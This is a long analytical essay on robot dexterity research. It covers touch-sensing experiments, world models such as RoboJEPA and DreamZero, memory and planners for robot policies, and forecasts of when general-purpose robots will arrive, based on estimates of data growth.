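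A policy trained with touch can do worse when its touch sensor fails than a policy trained without touch. In an experiment in *FELT* (2026), policies trained with touch succeeded in 62.5% of attempts on average across four tasks. Their success rate fell to 36% when the developers replaced the touch readings with zeros, while policies trained with cameras alone succeeded in 45% of attempts.

Laboratories cannot easily pool their touch recordings either. A reading may be a single number, a grid, an image or a sound, and Zorin and colleagues found that no single encoder (the part of the network that receives the signal) could handle them all. With an image encoder for the pressure grid, the success rate at moving a can fell from 85% to about 45%. Readings also depend on how hard and how fast the robot moves. Brooks's second premise therefore still largely holds, since laboratories can record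 touch but have no common format for it.

### The same robot with and without touch

Several teams have trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without touch readings, and two of these comparisons are especially informative. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) also removed the robot's wrist camera in some tests but kept the cameras that viewed the whole scene. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two humanlike hands with 22 joints each and gave credit for partial success.

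| Experiment | Tasks | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funk and colleagues | Lighting a match | 20% | 80% |
| Qin and colleagues | Inserting a test tube, inserting a peg, wiping a board | 58% | 79% |
| Yang and colleagues, with wrist camera | Taking a marker from an opaque bag, inserting a plug, wiping a board | 43% | 62% |
| Yang and colleagues, no wrist camera | The same | 19% | 67% |
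| Niu and colleagues | Six tasks, including turning a page and opening a lock | 42% | 65% |

When trying to light a match without touch, the robot often swept past the striking surface without making contact, or pressed too lightly or too hard. With touch but no camera, it mostly put the match in the wrong place.

Touch can also reveal invisible properties, such as weight. Zorin and colleagues had a robot pick up identical-looking cans, some empty and some full of marbles. Camera-only policies tended to use one average grip for both. Most policies with touch did at least slightly better and learned a separate grip for each weight.

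Wrist cameras provide some of the same information, which fits the result in *The Curse of Precision* that removing one made tight insertions harder. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a wrist camera added 24 percentage points to the camera-only average and touch added 47, so the wrist camera gave about half the benefit of touch. The wrist camera seemed to be enough for the wiping itself. Once the robot had picked up the eraser, it succeeded in 28 of 31 attempts with the wrist camera alone and in 39 of 42 with touch as well. The team used one robot and trained each policy only once, so these proportions could easily change.

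Touch does not always help. It made no difference when Yang and colleagues' robot placed a rigid block in a box. When Niu and colleagues simply added touch readings to Physical Intelligence's π0.5, its average score fell from 17% to 6%. How a network combines touch with its other inputs matters a great deal. *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) reports that appending touch readings to the other inputs raised success from 59% to 69%, and that letting the network relate the two more directly raised it to 80%.

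These robots also worked with far fewer than 17,000 receptors. Zorin and colleagues found no clear advantage from finer spatial detail, and the $35 magnetic pad did about as well as the $965 gel sensor at turning a container on a table. But those tasks were fairly coarse, and rolling a key between the fingers may need more detail.

Robots may not need large collections of touch data for every use of touch. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's general-purpose model control a simulated robot with gel sensors on its fingertips. The model had no extra robot training, only written guidance and sample touch images that it had extracted from demonstrations. On an insertion task, it succeeded in 31% of attempts without touch and 99% with touch. When the part jammed, the model tried other angles and positions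 if it had touch, but mostly kept pressing and retrying if it didn't.

Along with the gel images, the model received measurements of how deeply the object pressed into each gel and how far the gel's surface had shifted sideways. So engineers had done some of the signal preparation that Brooks calls for in his first premise. Simulated gels also don't tear or drift.

### More demonstrations instead of touch

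Most of these comparisons used a fixed number of demonstrations. Brooks makes the stronger claim that even very large amounts of video will not teach dexterity on their own.

Funk and colleagues tested this claim on a small scale by training match-lighting policies on 20, 45 and 70 demonstrations. The camera-only policy kept improving, and with 70 demonstrations it came close to the policy that had touch and only 20. In familiar conditions, then, adding touch helped more than tripling the data. With a different striking surface, the camera-only policy remained well behind even with 70. But 70 demonstrations is very few, and these policies had no large-scale pretraining on manipulation.

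The same team also found that training with touch data can help a robot that has no touch sensor in use. They hid the touch readings from the policy half the time during training, then tested it with the camera alone. Success rose from 20% to 40%, possibly because the policy had learned to recognize visual signs of contact. If this works on a larger scale, companies could put delicate sensors only on the machines that collect data, not on the robots they sell.

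Niu and colleagues used much more video. They pretrained their model on 22,889 hours of first-person human video without touch, then trained it on 100 hours of teleoperated robot data with touch. They also trained all the versions below on demonstrations of the test tasks.

| Training before the task demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18% |
| 100 hours of robot data with touch | 34% |
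| 22,889 hours of human video | 45% |
| Both | 65% |

The video added more than the robot data did, although Brooks calls video the wrong data. Even with all that video, removing touch from the full model cut the score from 65% to 42%. Of these experiments, this one is the best test of his claim with large amounts of video, and it suggests that video is useful but leaves out something important.

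Another way to follow Brooks's advice is to record touch while people work. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes policies trained on 150 robot demonstrations per task and increasing numbers of human demonstrations that included touch recordings. On three tasks, including screwing in a light bulb, average success rose from zero with no human demonstrations to 29% with 500 and 84% with 1,000. Such recordings can therefore be very useful, but human demonstrations without touch might have produced part of the increase.

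### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust AI, published a list of 15 household challenges, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Holson observed that robots trained on demonstrations had no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. That was enough to fold towels, so he chose tasks that he thought would require more. Brooks cited the list in his essay as an example of what humanoids would have to do.

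Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported that the company's robots had done most of them. The company had trained a separate model based on π0.6 for each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data.

| Event | What the robots did | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Went through a self-closing door | – |
| Laundry | Turned a sock inside out, folded an inside-out T-shirt | Hang up a dress shirt, because the gripper is too wide for the sleeve |
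| Tools | Used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, cleaned a window | – |
| Fingertips | Used a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without a tool |
| Wet tasks | Washed a greasy pan, cleaned peanut butter off the gripper, wiped a counter | – |

The robots had simple two-jaw grippers and no force sensors. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensing, and had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He explained that a camera near the fingers shows the rubber bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the policy can estimate the force from those images.

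This is strong evidence that cameras can replace touch on many tasks that seem to need it, but much weaker evidence that robots can work reliably in a home. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, although the company had not used its methods for learning from practice to raise that rate. Holson warned that changing the table, the lighting or the sock might cause a failure.

The version pretrained on robot data did far better than one that started from an ordinary vision-language model, which never succeeded at any of the tasks. Neither version had a sense of touch, so the result supports Physical Intelligence's view that Moravec's paradox is largely a matter of scarce data.

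Teleoperation also limits what the result shows. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is holding, so the dataset includes only tasks they can do through the robot by sight. A camera-only policy that learns these tasks shows only that the images contain enough information for them.

Holson's follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, lists the tasks that remained undone. Besides the shirt and the orange, it includes a stricter version of the key task, in which the robot must turn the key around in one hand and put it in the lock. New challenges include sorting a hand of playing cards and turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. These tasks require fingers that can move an object without letting go of it, so a robot may fail them because it lacks suitable hands or because it lacks touch.

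### Grippers and humanlike hands

Engineers developed the two-jaw gripper in the mid-1960s, and it is still the most common robot hand. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use, and no humanlike hand has led to a design that companies deploy. Holson worked on a robot with a 22-joint hand on one arm and a large gripper on the other. He used the gripper for most teleoperated tasks because the hand was hard to control and its cables were hard to keep tight.

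A gripper needs only a wrist position and one number for how far it opens. A humanlike hand may need positions for 20 or more finger joints. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a grasp depends on how all those joints move together. More motors alone therefore don't make a robot more dexterous, since an operator has to control them all and each hand design requires different commands.

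Grippers lead hands partly because they are more popular. *DexSuite* (2026) notes that the largest teleoperation datasets and most benchmarks use grippers, so policies for hands have had much less data to learn from. Human video could narrow this gap, because a humanlike hand can copy finger movements that a gripper cannot make.

Robot hands are already fairly capable. With touch sensing and about 100 demonstrations per task, Niu and colleagues' robot scored 96% at turning a page, 75% at moving an egg, 57% at dealing playing cards, 47% at opening a lock and 35% at screwing in a light bulb. The team's remaining hardware problems include sensors that distort or lose their calibration and palms without dense touch sensing.

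### What soft fingers do without a computer

The material of a hand can replace some sensing and computation. Suppose a gripper closes 1 millimetre too far on a hard object. The extra force on the object is the stiffness of the fingers times the error. Metal fingers with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre add 10 newtons, about the weight of a full litre bottle. Soft fingers at 0.5 newtons per millimetre add only half a newton, so they correct for the error immediately, without measuring it.

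Zorin and colleagues could observe such effects because they also trained policies that ignored the touch readings, so the sensors acted only as different fingertips. The robot moved the can successfully in 81% of attempts with soft, high-friction surfaces, compared with 62.5% with slippery ones. The 81% excludes one high-friction sensor. Including it would lower the figure to about 74%. The robot also inserted a plug more reliably with high-friction surfaces, succeeding in 25% of attempts compared with 10% with slippery ones.

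The slippery fingertips did better at turning a container on the table, with 60% success against 35% for the high-friction ones. Friction makes an object easier to hold, but the robot had to let the container slide a little, and the high-friction fingertips often lifted it or held it too firmly to turn. When the policies could use touch to control how firmly the robot held the container, both kinds of fingertip succeeded in 70% to 80% of attempts.

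Soft fingers also make force visible by bending. A wrist camera can film this bending, much as the camera in a gel sensor films its soft surface from behind. The wrist camera is cheaper and doesn't wear out from contact, but the fingers or the object can block its view, and it can't see the fingers inside an opaque bag.

### Which results would decide the question

A good test of Brooks's argument would train the same robot on hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of demonstrations, with and without touch. It would have to include tasks that operators can't do by sight alone, such as turning a key around in one hand, so the operators would need to feel the contacts.

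If the camera-only policies levelled off at a low success rate while the policies with touch kept improving, Brooks would be right about the data. It would also support him if touch helped just as much no matter how much video the robot had trained on. If the camera-only policies eventually caught up, touch would only reduce the amount of data needed, as it did for lighting a match in familiar conditions. The clearest evidence against him would be a robot without touch or force sensors that learned such tasks mainly from human video and then did them reliably in unfamiliar homes.

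Companies may add touch sensing before the question is settled. Figure, one of the two companies Brooks criticized, now puts touch sensors in its robots' fingertips, although it still pretrains on video of people.

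## World models, memory and planning

Most robot policies turn sensor readings directly into movements, without first predicting what those movements will do. Many also act on the current camera images alone. Several proposals for the missing principle would change this by adding a world model, a memory or a separate planner.

### LeCun's case for prediction

Behaviour cloning teaches a policy which movement an operator made in each situation, but not what would have happened after a different movement. Yann LeCun argues that acting well requires the ability to predict what different movements would do. A robot with this ability can predict the results of several movements in an unfamiliar situation and choose the best one.

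LeCun (2022) proposed such a design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In a talk that year, LeCun described how the robot would choose what to do:

1. It encodes its camera images as a description of the current state.
2. It proposes a sequence of movements, and the world model predicts the state after each one.
3. A cost function scores the predicted states, for example by how far the towel is from being folded.
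4. The robot adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost and carries out only the first movement or two.
5. It observes the result and starts again.

In an April lecture, LeCun (2026) included "guardrail" costs, which could rule out any plan that brings the arm too close to a person. A copying policy has no obvious place for such a rule because it never compares plans.

Searching through plans takes time, so LeCun also suggests training an ordinary fast policy on the results of the search. The robot would then search for plans when a job is new and use the fast policy for familiar jobs.

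LeCun wants the model to predict an abstract description of the scene, not the next image. Nobody can predict every crease in a falling towel, and a model that has to generate the image uses much of its capacity on such details. An abstract description can leave them out and keep what matters for the job, such as where the corners are. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

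A model that leaves out details and learns its own descriptions can make prediction trivially easy by describing every scene in the same way. Zhao and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained a model without any safeguard. A standard remedy, which takes the prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, raised success on LIBERO's simulated tasks from 70% to 94%. But the model could still drift towards features that hardly change over time, which are easy to predict but useless for following a moving object, so the team had to add a further correction.

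### RoboJEPA

The largest test of LeCun's design on robots came in October 2026 from Meta, his former employer. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) built on V-JEPA 2, an earlier Meta model that could already plan towards a goal without a task-specific policy. The researchers kept the image encoder from an updated version, V-JEPA 2.1, fixed, which prevents collapse. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded movements from 12 kinds of robot.

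The robot receives its goal as a picture of the finished job. Software encodes the picture as features z_goal and looks for the sequence of movements a that makes this distance as small as possible:

‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖₁

Here ẑ(a) is the model's prediction of the scene's features after those movements. The search starts with many random sequences, keeps the best, tries new ones close to them and repeats.

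Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error fell predictably with computation C, according to

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

This is a power law with a floor E and an exponent that changes as C grows. When fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters, it predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models two to three times as accurately as an ordinary power law.

The fit also suggests that the largest models are already close to the floor for their data and training method. However, the estimated floor depends on the choice of curve. For simulated kitchens, it is 0.171 with this formula and 0.075 with an ordinary power law. The fit is therefore only tentative evidence of the plateau that people who suspect a missing principle would expect.

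The team first trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. When it extended this to ten steps and added sharper images, the estimated floor also fell, along with the error. A floor in a fitted curve may therefore apply only to one training recipe, not to world models in general.

With more computation, models also gained new abilities in simulation, simpler ones first. They could steer an empty gripper after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and move while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They began to reach around obstacles at about 10²¹. None could push an object towards a target until about 10²², a hundred times the computation needed to steer the empty gripper.

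Zholus and colleagues then tried the models on a real arm, alongside two VLAs from Physical Intelligence.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

π0.5 never succeeded at lifting, but it must be able to lift, because it picked objects up and put them elsewhere in 53% of attempts. Zholus and colleagues suspect that it had rarely seen the word "lift" in its training data for this arm. A robot that plans towards a picture avoids this weakness, but someone has to supply the picture. On pick and place, the hardest of the three jobs, copying worked about twice as well as planning.

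The 8-billion-parameter model also took several seconds to plan only a few steps, even with several graphics chips working in parallel. RoboJEPA is good evidence that prediction improves with scale and that a robot can act on the predictions, but it does not yet support LeCun's stronger claim that doing so is a better way to control robots.

### Predicting video and movement together

A more popular approach skips the search and uses a world-action model, which generates the robot's next movements along with a prediction of how the scene will change. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains that developers build a world-action model on a model that already predicts video or changes in a scene, whereas they build a VLA on one that produces text about images. They hope that a model trained on millions of videos has learned how cloth falls and how doors swing.

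In *From Video to Action*, the humanoid company 1X uses two separate models. One generates a video of the robot doing the job, and the other works out which movements would take the robot from each frame to the next, a step called inverse dynamics.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced a model called DreamZero. In tests on real robots, it generalized to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading VLAs. It could also learn from video without recorded movements. After training on 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot, its performance on new tasks improved by over 42% relative to its earlier score.

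DreamZero and the VLAs had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether predicting the future helped. Zhao and colleagues isolated that effect with small models trained from scratch on 245 hours of robot data. They kept the network and training budget the same and added one objective, predicting four future frames in abstract form. Success rose from 72% to 96% on LIBERO, and from 2% to 27% on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as camera position and lighting. Other visual training objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of a video, generally helped less.

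This is the best evidence that prediction itself helps a policy learn, although the weak starting point left plenty of room for improvement. But XPENG's humanoid did worse after its developers added future frames, depth and object features to what the model had to predict.

In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model predict three-dimensional shape and the identity of objects as well as images. They report up to two to six times the performance of the strongest alternatives on precise two-handed tasks. The model can skip these predictions and produce only movements when speed matters more, so a robot may benefit from having learned to predict even when it acts without predicting.

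Companies that make image and video generators have now entered robotics. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a model that took first place on a simulated benchmark with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) argues that nobody can collect enough robot data for homes, whereas video is practically unlimited. On this argument, using a world model is a way around the shortage of robot data and doesn't imply that data matters less. *DreamDojo* (2026) names limited data coverage and a lack of recorded actions as major obstacles to building world models, so they face a data shortage too.

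### Dream-1 on unfamiliar robots

In October 2026, members of the DreamZero team launched a company, Dream Labs, and a commercial successor to DreamZero called Dream-1. According to the company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), customers can connect a two-armed robot to Dream-1 over the internet, from $3 an hour, and assign the robot tasks without any training specific to it. The company's videos show Dream-1 folding shirts, hanging up a mug and scooping cat litter. It can also control the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot.

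According to 吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, the model handles different robots by outputting where each gripper should go and how far it should open, leaving the joint angles to the robot's own software. Part of its success on new robots may therefore come from this shared format rather than from predicting the future. The Qwen team's standard layout for robot data also made skills easier to transfer, without any world model.

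With this format, Dream-1 doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so it may fail when an obstacle is in the way, a joint reaches its limit or a robot's proportions are too unusual. It works only with two-armed robots that have simple grippers, and it can't control walking or humanlike hands. Its average score was 59% in the company's own evaluation, and 吕 cautions that this isn't a success rate for homes or factories. When Dream-1 isn't good enough, customers can send the company a few demonstrations and have it adapt the model.

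That score is remarkable for robots the model has never controlled. But the published score doesn't come from a comparison with a VLA that had the same data and output format, so it is weak evidence for the principle.

### Generalist's "crutch"

Generalist thinks robotics will outgrow these borrowed models. In an essay explaining GEN-1, the company says it trained about 99% of the model's parameters from scratch (Generalist, 2026). Developers first used models trained on language because they had too little robot data, and Generalist calls this a "helpful crutch". It calls video "another crutch" and asks whether anyone will still want one when there is enough data from physical work.

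GEN-1's 99% success rate on several jobs makes this argument hard to dismiss. However, it combines the question of whether a robot model should start from a model trained on internet video with the separate question of whether it should learn to predict the future. A company with half a million hours of its own recordings may not need the internet video, but it could still train its model to predict what happens next in those recordings. Zhao and colleagues' small models also started from scratch, and prediction helped them a great deal.

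Generalist doesn't reject prediction either. It has spent over a year combining ideas from VLAs, world models and other methods, and objects mainly to treating them as rival camps. GEN-1 is therefore evidence that a robot can work without a borrowed model, at least with a very large dataset, but it doesn't show that prediction is unnecessary.

### Memory beyond the current image

The case for memory is simpler. Suppose a person puts an object in one of four identical closed drawers and then asks the robot to get it. A policy that receives only the current images has to guess. In *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.6 succeeded at this task 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

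The obvious solution is to give the policy all its past images, but processing 15 minutes of video from several cameras would make the robot far too slow. Torne and colleagues used two kinds of memory instead:

- For the recent past, the policy receives a few earlier frames, typically one per second. A video encoder combines them with the current frame and passes on no more data than a single frame would produce, so the robot can still react quickly.
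- For everything earlier, the model keeps a short written summary. After putting away three bowls, it might note that there are three bowls in the top right cabinet and leave out their colours.

The summaries also have to leave things out because the model did much worse when the team gave it a full list of its past instructions. In a good demonstration, "pick up the bowl" appears once. A robot that drops the bowl three times ends up with a list unlike any in its training data, which leads to further mistakes. The summary changes only when the robot succeeds, so it stays closer to the training data.

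With both kinds of memory, the robot could clean a kitchen or fetch the ingredients for a recipe, which require tracking events for up to 15 minutes. It did much worse without either one. Without the video, it sometimes kept washing the same plate because it couldn't tell how long it had been washing. Without the summary, it lost track of completed steps and forgot to close doors. The team ran only ten trials per policy for each job or recipe, but the failures are what one would expect from the missing information.

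Memory also helped a robot learn from human corrections. Torne and colleagues trained one policy with memory and one without on the same corrections, in which a person took over after a failed attempt. In one task, the robot had to open a fridge without knowing which side the door opened from. The policy with memory learned to try the other side after a failed attempt, while the one without it tended to repeat its mistake.

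Robots need a lot of data to learn to use memory, even though memory solves a problem that data can't. Earlier attempts to add memory often made robots worse, because policies learned to repeat their previous movements instead of responding to the scene. Torne and colleagues say their model avoided this because its pretraining data was varied. A version given video memory only in the final stage of training used it noticeably less well.

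The system still keeps nothing in memory after the job ends. A household robot would also benefit from remembering facts such as where its owner keeps the scissors. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) proposes a memory that accumulates such knowledge over long periods.

### A separate planner

In Google's Gemini Robotics 2, the planning model ER 2 directs a vision-language-action (VLA) model and uses video to check progress. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that this lets robots work for several minutes and correct failed steps.

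Checking a task's progress is difficult. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 placed moments from a video into the correct one of five stages of completion 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was better at finding the frame in which a key event happened, with 91.3% accuracy.

A month earlier, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had measured how much a planner adds. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* compares the same VLA's performance alone, with a simple planner and with a carefully designed one. The first three columns show results from simulation. The last shows results from a real robot that had to put 15 pieces of fruit on plates of the matching colour.

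| Set-up | Short jobs | Long jobs | Indirect instructions | Fruit placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 70% | 25% | 51% | 3 of 15 |
| Simple planner | 70% | 41% | 66% | 9 of 15 |
| Careful planner | 78% | 67% | 81% | 12 of 15 |

These gains are large and required no new robot demonstrations. The careful planner's simulated results are somewhat inflated, because it received exact information about which objects were touching. The real robot did not have this information and still did four times as well as the VLA alone, though the test used only 15 pieces of fruit.

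The simple planner made no difference to short jobs, such as moving one object. Planning helps a robot do the right things in the right order, but it helps much less if the robot can't grasp the object. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity is still a weakness of Google's system. That November, Google announced a VLA that Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as more dexterous and more reliable.

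Hu and colleagues found that letting the planner reason before answering helped a lot, while using a larger planner made little difference. The VLA's ability to follow instructions mattered much more than planner size. When they trained π0.5 narrowly on a single instruction, the whole system's success rate fell from 73% to 32%. Memory of earlier moments in the same attempt barely helped. Everything on the table was in view, so this fits Torne and colleagues' results.

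A VLA can also do some of its own planning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one that writes a short thought before moving, such as a note to bring the gripper closer to the clothes. This considerably improved its progress on jobs with several steps, like sorting laundry by colour. The model first turns "sort the clothes" into a written step, then turns that step into motor commands, and each of these is easier than getting from the instruction to motor commands directly.

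### Physics that engineers write down

Engineers were planning with models long before anyone trained one on video. In model-predictive control, which LeCun compares to his own design, a controller chooses the movements a₀, a₁, … that minimize

Σₜ cost(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The state s might contain the joints' angles and speeds, and f predicts the next state. The controller carries out the first movement, measures the new state and solves the problem again. The main difference from RoboJEPA is that in the classical version, engineers derive f from the laws of motion.

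An explicit model needs little data and extends to situations that nobody recorded. Holding a 1.5-kilogram pan 0.6 metres from the shoulder takes about 9 newton-metres of torque (1.5 × 9.8 × 0.6). The same equation works for a pan twice as heavy, whereas a learned policy that has handled only light pans may let the arm sag. Engineers can also check a controller built on an explicit model before using it, and diagnose its failures afterwards.

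A controller that uses written equations to move a pan needs the pan's weight and position. A towel is much harder to handle this way, for the same reasons that it is hard to simulate. Learned world models are less exact than written equations, but they cover cloth, food and clutter.

Most robots use both learned and classical methods. Classical controllers move the joints even in robots whose policies are entirely learned, and conventional software calculates the joint angles for Dream-1's grippers. Dream-1 has difficulty with obstacles and joint limits, which classical motion planning handles well, so adding it might take less effort than more training.

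### Intelligence that depends on a body

Supporters of embodied cognition doubt that a robot needs a detailed internal model. They argue that intelligence grows out of a body's constant interaction with its surroundings, which a system that learns mainly from recordings misses. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks made this case with robots built from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each of which linked sensors directly to motors. The robots sensed their surroundings again instead of consulting a stored model, which could be out of date.

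This worked well for moving around. Early Roombas cleaned floors without a map, and Hu and colleagues list Brooks's layers among the forerunners of today's systems that combine a planner with a VLA. It works less well when looking again doesn't help, as with the object in the closed drawer, or when a mistake can't be undone, as with a dropped glass.

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce the error, either by changing its expectations or by moving. To reach for a cup, a robot built this way would predict the feeling of its hand at the cup, and its motors would then move the hand until the prediction came true. The theory also gives a robot a reason to explore, since opening a drawer reduces its uncertainty about what is inside.

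Researchers have used active inference mostly for reaching, controlling robot arms and navigation, and more recently for rearranging objects in simulated homes. These experiments show that active inference can control a robot, but they give little evidence on whether it would beat a large pretrained policy at folding laundry. Testing that would require comparing the two with similar data and computing power.

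### A new principle or a better design

Memory is the strongest candidate for something that data can't replace, as the four-drawer example shows. But adding it hardly requires a new theory of intelligence. Engineers give the policy some earlier frames and a written summary, then train it in the usual way.

A planner may substitute for data. Hu and colleagues point out that a perfect VLA wouldn't need one. Today's VLAs do poorly on long tasks partly because developers train them on short recordings, so a VLA might learn to plan for itself if it were trained on enough long ones. Long recordings are expensive, and a planner that has already learned from text how people cook and clean is much cheaper.

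Prediction is the hardest case to judge. Zhao and colleagues' small model reached 27% on LIBERO-Plus when they added prediction, and their final model reached 84%. The final model had several further improvements, but it was also larger and was trained on about 6,400 hours of data instead of 245. Its success rate in unfamiliar conditions was still rising as they added more data.

The comparison with and without prediction used only the 245 hours of data, so it can't show whether more data would close the gap between the two. If it did, prediction would be a way to learn from less data, much as Generalist expects internet video to be. If the gap stayed the same or grew, LeCun would have a much stronger case that copying movements leaves out something essential.

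## Forecasts under each explanation

A forecast of general-purpose robots can refer to very different machines:

- a robot that does one job well enough for a factory or laundry to pay for it, using a policy that developers can retrain for other jobs
- a robot that does most chores in a home it has never seen
- a robot that can replace most manual labour, including work such as nursing and plumbing

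The dates for these could be decades apart, so two forecasters who seem to disagree may be talking about different robots.

Forecasters also have to decide whether a robot counts if people help it. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a July 2026 review of his own record, Brooks points out that Waymo's robot taxis rely on customer agents who take reports of failures, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. When Brooks made his predictions, "driverless" meant a car that needed none of this help. He wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that humanoid companies' plans for homes all involved a remote operator too. A company could therefore announce a household robot years before Brooks would agree that one exists.

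### Who expects what, and when

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence gave a median estimate of five years for a robot that runs a house by itself. He meant a robot that would have dinner ready at six and the laundry done on Saturdays for six months or a year. He hoped a robot would be doing one useful job for real customers within one or two years.

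More recent dates come from people who forecast AI in general. In November, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

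| Kind of robot | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One useful job | Levine, September 2025 | By September 2027, he hopes |
| One useful job | Erdil, November 2026 | Simple tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed in 2027 |
| Household chores | Levine, September 2025 | About 2030 |
| Household chores | Brooks, January 2018 | Getting around almost any US home: no earlier than 2030 for an expensive product, 2035 for an affordable one |
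| Household chores | Goldberg, September 2025 | Humanoid butlers not before 2035 |
| Most manual labour | Elon Musk, 2025 | Robots better than human surgeons by about 2030 |
| Most manual labour | Patel, November 2026 | Expert-level AI in every field by 2030 |
| Most manual labour | Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation in about 2040 |
| Most manual labour | Brooks, September 2025 | Not for decades |

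Some of these forecasts fit their category loosely. Surgery is only one job, though a very hard one. Musk's claim comes from an interviewer in The Robot Report, who did not quote him. Brooks's dates for home robots cover only moving around the home, so a robot that also did the chores would presumably come later.

Levine expects robots to develop as coding assistants did. They would start with a narrow job, such as making coffee, and take on more as they improved, until they ran the whole coffee shop. Patel objected that Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009 and that the cars had only just reached the road. Levine answered that machine perception is far better now and that mistakes in housework are usually less serious, so a robot can more often correct them and learn from them. Most people would let a child try to wash the dishes but would not let a five-year-old learn to drive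 alone.

Levine thinks the remaining problems require the right combination of known ideas rather than profoundly different ones, though he concedes that the combination can be just as hard to find. In setting his date, he therefore assumes that no principle is missing. Levine declined to give a figure when Patel asked what share of manual work robots would do in five years.

Goldberg's main reasons are dexterity and the data gap. He also wants to lower expectations before a bubble leads to a backlash, and he thinks the skilled trades will be safe for a long time.

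Brooks raises a safety problem that is separate from data, loop speed and principles. Full-sized walking humanoids keep their balance by putting a lot of energy into their motors, and a falling one can hit a bystander hard with its legs. A robot twice as large in every direction weighs eight times as much and needs about eight times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away from full-sized walking robots. A humanoid could therefore learn every chore and still be too dangerous for a kitchen, although a robot on wheels would be less likely to fall.

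### If robots lack data

On the data explanation, a date depends on a target and a rate of collection. Suppose that robots need 876 million hours, which is Goldberg's 100,000 years. In November 2025 Generalist had 270,000 hours and was adding about 10,000 a week. At that rate, the rest would take

(876,000,000 − 270,000) / 10,000 ≈ 87,600 weeks,

or about 1,700 years.

Five months later Generalist had 500,000 hours. If the dataset was growing exponentially, it doubled every

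5 / log₂(500,000 / 270,000) ≈ 5.6 months.

Growing from 500,000 to 876 million hours takes 10.8 doublings, or about five years. The dataset would reach that size in 2031, within a year of Levine's date for a household robot.

But the evidence for exponential growth is weak. Adding 230,000 hours in five months is about 10,600 a week, hardly more than the rate Generalist had already reported, so steady collection explains the two totals almost as well as doubling does, although the company said that collection was accelerating. Figure's contributors upload much more, about 300,000 hours of video a week, but even at that rate, collecting 876 million hours would take about 55 years.

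The target is at least as uncertain, so the table below includes several, starting with Generalist's 500,000 hours. Two come from the earlier calculation of how many hours Xiaomi's robots would need to reach 99% success, one using a failure rate slightly below the measured rate and the other using one slightly above it.

| Target | Hours | Adding 10,000 a week | Doubling every 5.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
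| Top of the range implied by Levine's comparison | 1 million | 1 year | 6 months |
| Xiaomi, if the failure rate was really 20% | 30 million | 57 years | 2.8 years |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years | 876 million | 1,700 years | 5 years |
| Xiaomi, if the failure rate was really 30% | 140 billion | 270,000 years | 8.5 years |

If data is collected at a steady rate, the forecast date depends almost entirely on how much data robots are assumed to need. A target a hundred times as large adds only about three years when collection keeps doubling, so whether the doubling can continue matters much more than the size of the target.

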